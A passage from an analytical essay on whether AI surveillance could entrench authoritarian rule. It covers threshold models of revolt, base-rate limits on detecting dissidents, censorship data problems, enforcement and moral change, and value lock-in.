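where f and F are the rewards of belonging to each side and N is the value of integrity. Suppose, as an illustration, that each side's reward is three times its share of support and that integrity is worth up to 2 points. The person then joins the opposition when 6S + 4x ≥ 5. A complete opponent joins on expecting a sixth of the public to do so, somebody in the middle waits for half, and even a complete loyalist changes sides at five-sixths. If cameras make open opposition cost one more point, the complete opponent waits for a third.

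Everyone therefore has a threshold. The sociologist Granovetter introduced the idea in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defining a threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before a given person does. Macy and Evtushenko repeat his best-known example, which has 100 people, but it works just as well with ten.

In the first town, the ten residents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, and two protesters are enough for the next, until all ten are protesting. The second town is identical except that the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, so nobody joins the first protester.

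These towns differ only slightly in discontent, but one has a revolution and the other has a single protester. A third town also has a single protester, but its other nine residents are content and would never join. An observer on the street couldn't tell the second and third towns apart. Now a visitor arrives in each town and joins the protest.

| Town | Residents' thresholds | Residents protesting at first | Residents protesting after one visitor joins |
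|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Third | 0, and nine who never would | 1 | 1 |

In the second town, the visitor brings the number of protesters to two, so both people with a threshold of 2 join. With four protesting, the next two residents join, and this continues until everyone is protesting. The residents were discontented all along, but each hid it because the others did. In *Now out of Never*, his later article on the revolutions of 1989, Kuran argues that by hiding their discontent, East Europeans misled even themselves about the chances of a successful uprising.

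This explains why a revolution can surprise everyone yet look inevitable afterwards. Once it succeeds, people reveal grievances they had hidden, which gives historians many causes to cite. It may also explain why new revolutionary governments are quick to repress their former allies, since their leaders have just seen how fast support for a government can disappear.

It is weaker as a theory of how often this happens. Kuran chose to study revolutions that nobody had foreseen, and these cases don't show how many discontented societies never had one. Nobody can measure thresholds in advance, so almost any outcome fits some set of them. But Xu's dormitory experiment supports one part of the mechanism, because surveillance deterred students mainly by lowering the number of others they expected to join.

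Surveillance can interrupt the chain in two ways. It can raise everyone's threshold, though a larger shock may still bring down the government. It can also let police remove the few people with the lowest thresholds, which Xu's figures on political prisoners suggest Chinese counties did. If the police arrest the first protester in the first town, the other nine stay at home but are as unhappy as before.

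Both outcomes depend on safety in numbers. Kuran assumes that opposing the government becomes more attractive as more people do it, which is realistic if police can arrest ten people but not a million. If they could identify and punish a million as easily as ten, a large crowd would offer little protection, and thresholds might rise so high that no visitor could set off the chain.

### When surveillance helps people coordinate

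In the *American Journal of Political Science*, Nandong considers two opposite effects of surveillance on protest. Surveillance can frighten citizens, but it can also help them coordinate.

The threshold example suggests one way that coordination could happen. Suppose the second town's government buys cameras, which raise everyone's threshold by one. If nothing else changed, even the lone protester would stay at home. But people may also ask why the government bought them. If they conclude that it expects trouble, and that many of their neighbours must be unhappy too, someone who now needs three companions may expect to find five. Which effect is larger would depend on how much people already knew about their neighbours' discontent. They would learn little from the cameras if everyone already complained openly, but a lot if each resident had thought they were alone.

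Fear had the stronger effect in Xu's dormitory experiment, but the students had already read that residents were discussing a petition, so they could not learn from the surveillance that others were unhappy. A government would also avoid signaling that people are unhappy if it bought its cameras quietly or to catch thieves.

### Stable and fragile conformity

The models differ in who puts pressure on a dissenter, and this largely determines how lasting they expect conformity to be.

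| Model | Source of the pressure | What happens to conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and Bénabou | Neighbours' opinions | Lasts while rules lag behind values |
| Tirole, bundling | Strangers who want to avoid cheats | Stable if ties are weak and dissent is rare |
| Tirole, guilt by association | Friends protecting their own scores | Stable or absent, depending on expectations |
| Kuran | The apparent strength of each side | Looks stable but can collapse suddenly |
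| Nandong | Surveillance itself | Stable if fear is stronger, fragile if coordination is |

In Ali and Bénabou's model, citizens cannot revolt, so conformity ends only when the ruler learns that values have changed. The ruler can prevent most of the problem by protecting privacy, and a well-informed one would. The danger is greater with a ruler who mistakes obedience for agreement. In Kuran's model, citizens can revolt, so the same ignorance threatens the government, because officials who cannot see discontent cannot make concessions in time.

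Tirole's bundling comes closest to a stable system because strangers have their own reasons to want the information in the score, so the system does not depend on people keeping silent. But his conditions are hard to meet. China's local schemes often lacked a central pool of data, and much of Rongcheng's scoring took place in villages, where people presumably knew their neighbours well. A bundled score would be better suited to anonymous dealings in a large city or an online market.

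The three models set out in detail here also leave out some things that matter over a long period. Nobody in them gets used to a camera or learns from experience that penalties are rare, as people in Chen and Zhan's study apparently did. More importantly, enforcement never changes people's private values in the models of Ali and Bénabou, Tirole, and Kuran. People may hide what they think, and in Ali and Bénabou's model society's values may change for outside reasons.

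If enforcement did change minds, fragile conformity could become stable without anyone noticing. In the second town, one visitor was enough to bring everyone into the street. If the two residents with a threshold of 2 died and were replaced by two younger people who had never heard the government criticized, the same visitor would draw no one out, and it would take two visitors to start the chain. After a few more replacements, the town would be like the third one, where the other residents really are content. Throughout this time, an observer in the street would have seen a single protester.

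## Prediction errors and distorted data as limits on automated repression

In Kuran's model, police could stop a revolution before it began by arresting the few people willing to protest first. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI will never reliably identify those people, however much it improves.

Software that looks for likely dissidents gives each person a score, and police act against people who score above a chosen cut-off. With a lower cut-off, police catch more opponents but also punish more innocent people, who may turn against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They expect it to last because opponents are rare, citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials falsify the data.

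### Ten opponents in a million people

Suppose a city of 1,000,000 people has 10 real opponents of the government, and a test correctly flags 99 per cent of opponents and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. On average, it will find 9.9 of the opponents, but it will also flag 1 per cent of the other residents, or about 10,000 people. Only about one flag in a thousand will be correct. A test with 90 per cent accuracy for both groups, which would still be impressive for predicting dissent, would find nine opponents and flag about 100,000 innocent people.

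Anastasopoulos and Lian use almost the same example and conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". They are probably right, but a ruler may not need a perfect one. The figure of 10,000 depends on the cut-off score, which the police can change. The table shows results for the same city at different cut-offs. It assumes that the scores of opponents and of everyone else follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the second row matches the test above.

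| Cut-off | Opponents found (of 10) | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.0 | 92,000 |
| 99 per cent accurate both ways | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| High | 9.1 | 440 |
| Very high | 6.3 | 8 |

At the highest cut-off, police would investigate about 14 people, six of them opponents. They would miss the other four opponents, so the dilemma remains, but many rulers would gladly accept that result. However, the bell curves make the software look more accurate than it would be in a real city, because they include hardly any innocent people with very odd habits, and a real city has many.

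### Whether more checks would help

Police can also retest the people they have flagged. If a second test is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it will wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the 10,000 innocent people, or about 100. A third such test would leave about one, while still flagging nearly all the opponents. Better AI could therefore help police a great deal if it supplied new and independent evidence about each person.

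Different programs' errors are seldom independent. If a historian collects banned pamphlets for her research, one program might flag her reading, another her purchases, and a third her letters to exiles. All three would be wrong for the same reason, her job. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 innocent people have a harmless trait like this that causes every test to flag them.

| Tests failed | Opponents still flagged | Innocent people still flagged, independent errors | Innocent people still flagged, a tenth always misread |
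|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 1,090 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 1,001 |

With shared errors, the third test achieves almost nothing, and no number of further tests would bring the total below 1,000.

A careful investigator can break this pattern by asking the historian what she does for a living. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that human checks create a bottleneck and give up the speed that made AI attractive. But if each of the 10,000 cases took an officer one day, 40 officers could review them all in a year, which a city of a million could afford. A harder problem is that the officers may not want to clear anyone. In Xinjiang, where reviewers had to presume guilt, human checks removed few errors.

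### Common and visible breaches

The argument from rare targets is much weaker when many people openly break a rule. Suppose 100,000 of the million residents break a dress rule. The same test correctly flags 99,000 of them and wrongly flags 9,000 of the 900,000 who comply, so about 92 per cent of its flags are right. A second check is also more likely to be independent of the first, because a reviewer can look at the photograph and see whether a woman's hair is covered. A reviewer can't check a prediction that she will join a protest next year in this way.

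Successful enforcement makes the flags less reliable because it makes breaches rarer. If only 1,000 people still break the rule, the test finds 990 of them and wrongly flags 9,990 others, so about 9 per cent of its flags are correct. One independent check of the pictures would bring that back to about 91 per cent.

Enforcing outward conformity is therefore easier than predicting dissent. This is an inference from the arithmetic that no study cited here has tested directly, but it fits Anastasopoulos and Lian's view that AI is better at recognising known suspects than at finding unknown ones. The long-run risk depends mostly on the easier task, because a government that controlled how people dressed, worshipped and spoke in public might not need to know who privately disagreed. It would still need people to comply after being caught, which many Iranian women refused to do.

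Citizens can protect themselves only to a limited extent by adapting. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. When police start watching for certain words, journeys or contacts, people use other words and leave their phones at home. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. But many of these evasions are visible, so a government can ban them or treat them as suspicious, as Xinjiang's police platform did when people gave up their smartphones.

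### The White Paper protests and the end of zero-COVID

False positives restrain a ruler only if they damage the ruler politically. Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is zero-COVID, China's policy of eliminating every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. They describe its end as "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control, provokes a backlash and then abruptly relaxes it.

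Local officials had good reason to be overcautious. Thornton (2023), in *The A4 Movement*, cites a Bloomberg count of more than 4,000 officials dismissed, demoted or otherwise disciplined over 51 outbreaks by May 2022. Nobody faced comparable penalties for locking down too many healthy people. Before the Communist Party's congress that October, up to 300 million people were living under some form of lockdown.

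On 24 November 2022, a fire in a tower block in Ürümqi, Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. The building had been locked down for more than 100 days, although officials classed the area as low-risk. Thornton writes that someone had welded the exits shut from outside. Officials denied this and blamed the victims' weak "self-rescue skills".

Students held vigils in several cities. At a university in Nanjing, where staff had reportedly removed posters commemorating the dead, a student stood in silence holding a blank sheet of A4 paper. A man snatched it from her, and she stayed there with her arms raised as if still holding it. A video spread quickly, and crowds in Beijing and Shanghai copied her. That weekend, protests and vigils took place in at least 39 cities. Some people called for Xi Jinping, China's leader, to step down.

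People knew what the blank paper meant, but it had no words for a censor's software to match. Carrozza and colleagues add that people briefly see one another's complaints online before censors remove them, and can infer from the removal that something important has happened.

On 7 December the government announced its biggest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests.

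The protests probably affected the timing of the exit from zero-Covid more than the decision to exit. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, calls their role "important, albeit secondary". The Omicron variant was spreading despite the lockdowns, manufacturing had shrunk for four straight months, and local governments were short of money. Xi had begun to relax the policy on 10 November, two weeks before the fire. In Pei's view, the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of a party newspaper, gives them more weight in the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, but he too describes them as speeding up the change.

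Zero-COVID is also an imperfect example of prediction error. Some health codes misjudged people, but officials deliberately locked down whole districts knowing that most residents were healthy. The protests show that people may resist when restrictions disrupt much of the population. A search for a few dissidents would affect far fewer people. The test in the imaginary city wrongly flagged 1 per cent of residents, whereas the lockdowns before the congress covered about a fifth of China's population.

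Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, says in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that Chinese officials tolerate many false positives to avoid missing anyone. She would not expect much backlash if the mistakes hurt only a small share of people. Margaret Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, San Diego, adds that more accurate systems might provoke less opposition and so strengthen surveillance. If she is right, better AI helps rulers even if it never removes the trade-off.

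### How repression spoils the data

An AI system has to learn what dissent looks like from examples, and people who are afraid to express dissent provide few. Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". The more a government represses people, the less its AI can learn from what they write, and the worse the AI performs.

*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes a study by Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue University, who scored 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. He found that censorship software became less accurate as repression increased, especially in political crises, when people suddenly wrote things that had rarely appeared in its data. Adding more censored posts barely helped,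 but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where Chinese censors had no control, improved accuracy significantly.

Yang's study is stronger evidence than an argument from first principles because it uses real posts and a real company's model. However, it measures how well software classifies posts, not whether a government that misses some of them is more likely to fall. A police force could also collect foreign posts, as Yang did. Yang's result suggests this would be a partial remedy, but Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, doubts it would solve the problem, since people inside China use puns, homophones and cultural references that rarely appear abroad.

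Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist in exile, advises Chinese people on foreign platforms to write plainly, so that censors cannot collect examples of coded language. That might protect the codes, but it would also supply more of the open criticism that improved the software in Yang's experiment.

The same distortion affects general-purpose language models. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that Baidu Baike, an online encyclopaedia that follows Chinese censorship rules, has more than 27 million entries, while Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million. According to *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publishing it, and developers of Chinese language models increasingly use its text. Yang also reports that when ChatGPT was asked why Mao Zedong was a great leader, its answer in Chinese contained more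 praise than its answer in English. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, have since examined how governments shape these models.

A model that repeats propaganda may still be a capable censor, because a developer can instruct it to look for criticism of Mao, for example. Newer models can often work out an unfamiliar pun from the words around it, so the shortage of examples may hinder them less than it did the software Yang tested. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that language models and other AI are turning China's controls into a "precision instrument" and helping the party suppress dissent in advance.

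These systems are sometimes imprecise. Pan was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to plan her relatives' visit to the Great Wall when it mentioned Mao, and the whole conversation disappeared, including the ticket prices. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy: How Automated Censorship Works in China*, tested a censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They think its main strength is sorting information and profiling users on a large scale. A few misread posts matter less for profiling, because a profile can draw on hundreds of posts. Law reports that human reviewers still make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

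### Officials who falsify the figures

Local officials also distort the data. Central leaders can't watch every local official, so they judge them by statistics, and *Juking the Stats*, an article on economic figures in China, explains that this gives officials a reason to manipulate the numbers. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the same with AI. Local officials hide trouble when leaders demand stability and exaggerate it when leaders demand vigilance, as Xinjiang's police did to meet their arrest quotas.

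Official data can be very inaccurate, as China's infection figures were in December 2022. Pei notes that the National Health Commission reported 4,128 cases on 23 December, a day it later identified as the peak of a wave that infected an estimated 80 per cent of the population. Software trained on those figures would have classified the peak as a day with few infections.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) cited such problems in *Spirals of Delusion* to argue that AI could make autocrats more deluded. They were answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had suggested in 2018 that AI might turn a dictatorship's concentration of information from a weakness into an advantage. Suppose software rates one district as disloyal, so the police send more officers there. The officers record more offences, and the next version of the software, trained on those records, rates the district even worse.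 This can happen in a democracy too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties have more freedom to point it out there. Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and Yang's study as the harder work of testing a similar idea.

AI could also remove some of the falsification. Roberts notes that governments have had to rely on human watchers whose interests differ from their own, and that machines might replace some of them. A minister who can search a city's camera footage does not have to rely on the mayor's report of how many people joined a protest. Again, the technology helps most with monitoring what people do in public. The footage would not show what the people who stayed at home thought, and the ruler in Ali and Bénabou's model is misled by the same lack of information.

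### Fear of a system that makes mistakes

An inaccurate system may still deter people. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept this and call it the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. People who believe that AI monitors everything censor themselves, even if it doesn't. The systems' actual capabilities probably deter people too, since Beraja and colleagues found signs that face recognition reduced unrest in China.

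The base rate calculation is little help in judging deterrence. In the imaginary city, only one flag in a thousand was right, which is a problem for the police. But joining the opposition would still raise a resident's chance of being flagged from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, and a resident deciding whether to join would take little comfort from the many innocent people on the list.

An opponent's risk also depends on how many flags the police act on. If they can investigate only 100 of the roughly 10,000 and choose them at random, an opponent's chance of being investigated falls to about 1 per cent. The police then depend on people not knowing this. Anastasopoulos and Lian think the deterrent effect weakens when people see the system fail, and they cite experiments in which people became less willing to take an algorithm's advice after watching it make mistakes. Those experiments did not test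 whether people also become less afraid of being arrested because of an algorithm. Chen and Zhan's finding that compliance faded in China is more relevant, although better follow-up might have prevented the decline.

Automated penalties would reduce the need for a bluff. If the police could block travel or bank accounts for everyone on the list without sending officers, an opponent would again face a 99 per cent chance of punishment. The police would also punish about 10,000 innocent people, and a government that cared only about deterrence might accept that.

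## Whether full enforcement would stop moral and legal change

Software is better at catching people who openly break a rule than at finding secret dissidents, so a government could get closest to full enforcement with rules about outward conduct. Some of those rules would probably be mistaken, as many past ones were. The argument that full enforcement would preserve them runs as follows:

1. Some rules are mistaken.
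2. Societies often discover a mistake because some people break the rule and others see the result.
3. Full enforcement prevents people from breaking the rule.
4. Mistaken rules therefore last longer.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the third is nearly true by definition. Most disagreement is about the second, because societies may have other ways of finding their mistakes.

### From Mill to Schneier and Penney

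The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people need "different experiments of living" for the same reason they need different opinions. Nobody is infallible, and people can prove the worth of a way of life only by trying it. Mill accepted that few people's experiments would improve on existing practice, but nobody can identify those few in advance, so a society has to leave room for many that fail. He limited this freedom to things people do at their own risk, without injuring others.

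Mill wanted society to permit such experiments, and Moxie Marlinspike's *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013) considers what happens when the law forbids them. Marlinspike, who helped create the messaging app Signal, wrote it days after the first Snowden revelations. He pointed out that Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, although its sodomy laws had made gay sex a crime until 2001. Colorado and Washington had just legalised recreational cannabis, which residents could previously use only by breaking the law. He thought it "quite unlikely" that either change would have happened if these states had enforced their laws perfectly since the 1850s.

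Moxie argues that free speech would not have been enough, because people's desires depend on what they have experienced. Hearing a debate about an unfamiliar way of life changes their desires less than living that way or knowing someone who does.

In *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, the security expert Schneier (2018) argued that gay people first needed privacy to experiment, find one another and organise, and that living openly won over the majority only later. He also expects surveillance to produce new bans, because when people can see everything their neighbours do, some will demand laws against gambling, dancing or whatever else offends them.

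The claim has become stronger over time. In their 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney write that social progress "becomes impossible" to the extent that AI surveillance chills such experiments. The qualifier "to the extent that" matters because if surveillance stops only some experiments, the same reasoning shows only that progress becomes harder.

### Penney's theory of conformity

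Lawyers usually explain chilling effects as deterrence. Someone hears about a vague law, weighs the risk of punishment and decides to keep quiet. In his book *Chilling Effects*, Penney argues that this explanation fits the evidence badly, because people are less rational and know less about the law than it assumes. He thinks chilling effects are mostly a form of conformity, in which people who feel watched or threatened do what they think their group expects, often without noticing. *The Conforming Effect*, a law article, also draws on social psychology to argue that surveillance makes people conform without realising it. Te-Ying Chen (2026), in *Book review*, illustrates Penney's theory with a crowded bus stop, where people queue, though no law requires it, because others might scold them for pushing in.

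Penney described four factors that strengthen the effect in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*:

- **Observation:** people know that someone is watching.
- **Uncertainty:** they don't know what the law forbids or what will happen to their data.
- **Personalisation:** the threat is aimed at them or their group.
- **Power and authority:** the watcher can do them serious harm.

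An instant fine from the state, addressed to a named person, would score highly on observation, personalisation and power, but might score low on uncertainty. A driver who knows that a camera fines everyone above 50 miles per hour and has no other purpose can relax at 49. On Penney's theory, accurate and predictable enforcement could therefore chill lawful conduct less than arbitrary enforcement does. Cameras that keep their footage for unannounced purposes would chill it more than cameras that only issue fines.

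The evidence for the theory includes Penney's study of Wikipedia traffic, which found a chilling effect after the Snowden revelations. He told Hendrix that MIT researchers had found a similar effect in Google searches for sensitive terms. Penney and the law professor Danielle Citron found another, in both searches and Wikipedia traffic, after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. All three studies are simple before-and-after comparisons, but they suggest that surveillance discourages lawful reading, which is one way to learn that a rule is mistaken without breaking it.

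Penney's theory also gives a reason to doubt that surveillance would make everyone alike. People conform to the group they identify with, so pressure can push members of an extremist group further from the mainstream. Penney considers this a danger to democracy, but the same mechanism might also help a persecuted minority keep its way of life.

### Same-sex relationships

In 1960 every American state had a law against sodomy. The number had fallen to 25 by 1986 and to 13 by 2003, according to *Lawrence v. Texas*, the US Supreme Court decision that struck down the remaining laws that year.

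Undetected law-breaking mattered a great deal to moral and legal change on gay relationships. In *Lawrence v. Texas*, the US Supreme Court found that states had tended not to enforce sodomy laws against consenting adults in private. The laws still did harm, and Rutgers' *Flagrant Conduct*, a review of a book about the case, describes how they gave police the opportunity and incentive for abuse. But weak enforcement allowed gay couples to live together for decades. Under full enforcement, they would have had to choose between punishment and celibacy, and their relatives and neighbours would have known far fewer gay couples.

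According to a commentary from Salem Press, activists also changed attitudes towards same-sex couples in the decades before the ruling. Much of their advocacy consisted of people publicly saying that they were gay. That was lawful, but under full enforcement it would have invited an investigation, so the advocacy depended partly on police choosing not to investigate. Some reform did not need a mass movement or people coming out publicly. Illinois became the first state to repeal its sodomy law in 1961, eight years before the Stonewall riots, as part of a general revision of its criminal code.

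The case that ended the remaining sodomy laws began in 1998, when sheriff's deputies in Houston responded to a report about a gun and arrested John Lawrence and Tyron Garner in Lawrence's apartment. They were fined $200 each and challenged the law. Carpenter (2004) argues in *The Unknown Past of Lawrence v. Texas* that the deputies probably did not see them having sex. Lawrence later told Carpenter that they had been watching television. A perfectly accurate system might therefore never have produced this case, although it would have produced many others.

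More cases would not necessarily have ended sodomy laws sooner. Michael Hardwick challenged Georgia's law after a police officer found him having sex with a man in his own bedroom, and the US Supreme Court ruled against him in 1986. The Court reversed itself in 2003 in Lawrence v. Texas, which had similar facts. It cited the states that had dropped their laws, decisions by the European Court of Human Rights, and how little the remaining states enforced theirs. Enforcement gave judges an opportunity to end these laws both times, but they took it only after opinion had changed, and weak enforcement had made that change easier.

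### Cannabis

Moxie Marlinspike asked how people could have decided to legalise cannabis if nobody had ever used it. In 2012, when Colorado and Washington voted to legalise it, about 30 million Americans used the drug and police made roughly 750,000 cannabis arrests, or one for every 40 users. Many voters could therefore judge its effects from their own or their friends' experience, and full enforcement would have removed most of this evidence.

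Full enforcement would not have removed all the evidence about cannabis. Doctors can run trials of an illegal drug if the government licenses them, and Americans could also look at the Netherlands, where "coffee shops" had sold cannabis since the 1970s. The Dutch example partly supports Moxie's argument, because the drug remained illegal there and the authorities chose to tolerate the shops. If every country had fully enforced its ban, other countries would have had no such example to learn from.

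Open advocacy played a larger and more direct part in changing cannabis laws than in changing sodomy laws. Californians legalised medical cannabis by popular vote in 1996, and Colorado and Washington also changed their laws by ballot. Supporters could collect signatures and vote without revealing whether they had ever used the drug.

Court cases were less important in the United States, though one did bring an early success. Irwin Ravin, a lawyer, deliberately got himself arrested and challenged the law, and in 1975 Alaska's Supreme Court allowed adults to keep small amounts of cannabis at home. People can sometimes also challenge a law without breaking it. In 2015 four Mexicans won the right to grow and use cannabis by applying for a permit and suing when the health regulator refused.

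Undetected use probably did more for cannabis reform than enforcement did. But arrests also helped, because campaigners could point to the number of people with criminal records and to the much higher arrest rate among black Americans.

### Grant's case for strict enforcement

In his inaugural address of 1869, reprinted by Salem Press, President Ulysses Grant promised to enforce every law, whether or not he approved of it. He knew no way to get bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution". He gave no evidence, but several legal scholars have since made similar arguments. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* (Re, 2016) quotes Jane Bambauer, who thinks legislators will revise an irrational law if a senator's daughter is as likely to be caught as anyone else. Eugene Volokh expected a city to react if its traffic cameras caught many people breaking a speed limit that was too low.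 In *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, published by Anchoring Truths, the lawyer Steven Foster makes the same prediction about cameras that catch drivers going one mile per hour over the limit.

This mechanism works best when a majority breaks the rule. If 60 of every 100 voters drive slightly too fast, fining all 60 creates a majority for a higher limit. But if three of every 100 are in same-sex relationships, punishing them creates only three angry voters, who would need to persuade 48 others. Full enforcement would also make it harder for those 48 to see what the three were asking for.

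Weak enforcement can also help end a law. Opponents of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, pointed to illegal bars, gangsters and lost tax revenue, and the country repealed it in 1933. Schneier is right that effective enforcement would have weakened some of the best arguments for repeal. He also suggests that with modern surveillance the ban might have lasted to this day, which is doubtful, since most adults in 1933 could remember drinking legally.

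Re explains in a piece of legal fiction why even-handed enforcement might not bring repeal. He imagines the Watcher, a machine that detects nearly every crime and publishes the offenders' names. At first it identifies far more drug users than the courts can handle, and many people call for milder laws. But the named offenders are too stigmatised to lobby effectively, and the wealthy ones ask for mercy instead of repeal. Employers and parents like knowing who uses drugs. Then drug use falls because people expect to be caught. This makes it feasible to punish those who continue, and the campaign for repeal stalls.

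A story cannot show that this would happen, and Re accepts that results would differ between crimes and places. But the story identifies a timing problem for Grant's argument. Pressure for repeal is greatest while many people are still breaking the law, and full enforcement may stop them before the law changes.

Grant's supporters can reasonably reply that patchy enforcement protects bad laws too. In Re's story, the speaker says that most drug laws would not have lasted a week if police had enforced them against the children of prosecutors and chief executives. Tolerated law-breaking is an unfair way to discover mistakes in the law, because some people get to experiment while others go to prison.

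Officials with complete records could remove this unfairness by enforcing the law evenly, but they could also punish selectively, as Tokson warns about minor offences. Moxie's example of an obscure offence is possessing a lobster below a certain size, which is a federal crime even if the lobster came from a shop. A system that detects every offender but punishes only the government's critics would preserve bad laws as effectively as patchy policing does, and would discourage people from criticising those laws.

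### Discretion after automatic detection

Today, police can give a warning, prosecutors can drop a case, juries can acquit and governments can pardon if they think a rule should not apply. In Anchoring Truths, Foster argues that no law can anticipate every situation, so removing this discretion would force people to obey unjust laws more strictly. He also worries that people who obey out of fear will not learn to judge right and wrong for themselves.

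Discretion can also expose a bad law. In 1830 English bankers petitioned Parliament to end the death penalty for forgery, because juries were refusing to convict forgers, which left the banks unprotected. Parliament abolished the penalty within a few years.

Re expects automatic detection to shift discretion rather than end it. Police and prosecutors would lose power because everyone could see which offenders they had let off. Legislatures would gain power because they could decide which offenses were detected. Once guilt was rarely in doubt, trials would be mostly about mercy. Juries might acquit people who faced excessive sentences, which would encourage legislators to reduce those sentences. This could preserve a way to reform the law on serious crimes, but it would do little for someone fined automatically for littering, who would never see a jury.

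Legislatures would also be tempted to make more rules. In Re's story, they ban being late for meetings and failing to brush one's teeth twice a day, until the Supreme Court, partly to protect nonconformity, limits the Watcher to laws that serve a substantial public interest. Other characters propose that the Watcher catch only one crime in three, to leave room for experiments, but nobody can explain to victims why catching the offender should be left to chance.

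### Good rules, and changes that broke no law

The victims have a point, because gaps in enforcement protect bad conduct as well as useful experiments. For example, federal prosecutions under Grant broke up much of the first Ku Klux Klan in the early 1870s. After the federal government stopped protecting black southerners' rights later that decade, white officials and mobs kept most of them from voting until the 1960s. Here the law was ahead of common practice, and stricter enforcement would have brought moral progress sooner.

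Mill's limit helps to separate such cases from cannabis and same-sex relationships, because the Klan put other people at risk. People disagree about what counts as harm, and opponents of cannabis and gay relationships claimed that both harmed society. But crimes like assault and theft usually have victims who can report them, so police could investigate those reports thoroughly without watching everyone or interfering with consenting adults. The main drawback is that this would fail victims who are too frightened to report, such as many people with violent partners.

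Full enforcement would not make change impossible, because some large changes have happened without law-breaking. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 through petitions and lobbying. Many countries have abolished the death penalty, though citizens had no way to disobey it. In both examples, people could argue in public, and later reformers could point to countries that had already made the change.

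Surveillance threatens these alternatives when it extends to speech. In the online experiments reported in *Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025), Americans expressed less conservative views on gender and race when they knew their answers might be published. They faced social disapproval, not punishment by the state, and the study did not test whether such silence delays changes in the law. But it shows that people may hide unpopular opinions even where speech is legal. If they do, support for a rule can fall without their neighbours or the government noticing, as in Ali and Bénabou's model.

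A weaker claim is therefore more convincing. Full enforcement would probably slow change where speech is also watched, especially when a rule affects a small minority whose way of life others understand mainly by seeing it. Nobody has measured how long the delay would be, but even with weak enforcement and mostly free speech, 42 years passed between the Illinois repeal and *Lawrence*. A government that also banned campaigns for repeal could delay change much longer.

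## Whether automated police could lock in a ruling group's values

A long delay in correcting a bad rule is not lock-in, because the people who want the change may still win. To lock in their values, rulers would have to block every means by which governments and their values have changed in the past. Automated police would block some of these and barely affect others.

### Why past regimes changed

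Totalitarian governments demand complete obedience and impose an ideology on everyone. Most have been short-lived. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether such regimes fail because of inherent weaknesses or bad luck. If it was bad luck, future rulers could learn from earlier regimes' mistakes and last much longer.

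*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2023 Forethought paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, lists four sources of past change: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and rebellion.

Foreign armies ended Nazi rule, but a regime can also weaken when its people see that life is better abroad. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Automated police could stop most citizens from meeting foreigners or reading their news. They could not stop an invasion, though, and officials who deal with other countries would still see how people live there. Caplan thinks a totalitarian state is never quite safe while free ones exist, because some of those officials are its next generation of leaders.

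A leader's death has often mattered more than any protest. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan considers succession the biggest source of ideological change in both communist China and the Soviet Union. He wrote on Econlib (2010) that Stalin, in Mikhail Gorbachev's place, would have saved Soviet rule by murdering a few million people. Nobody can test that, and Stalin would have inherited the same stagnant economy. Death may also matter less than Caplan thinks. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

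Automating the police would not by itself help solve the succession problem. If the Soviet police had obeyed Gorbachev perfectly, they would have carried out his reforms. To preserve a founder's values, the machines would need the authority to judge each successor and overrule any who departed from those values. Giving machines that authority is a much bigger step than automating the police.

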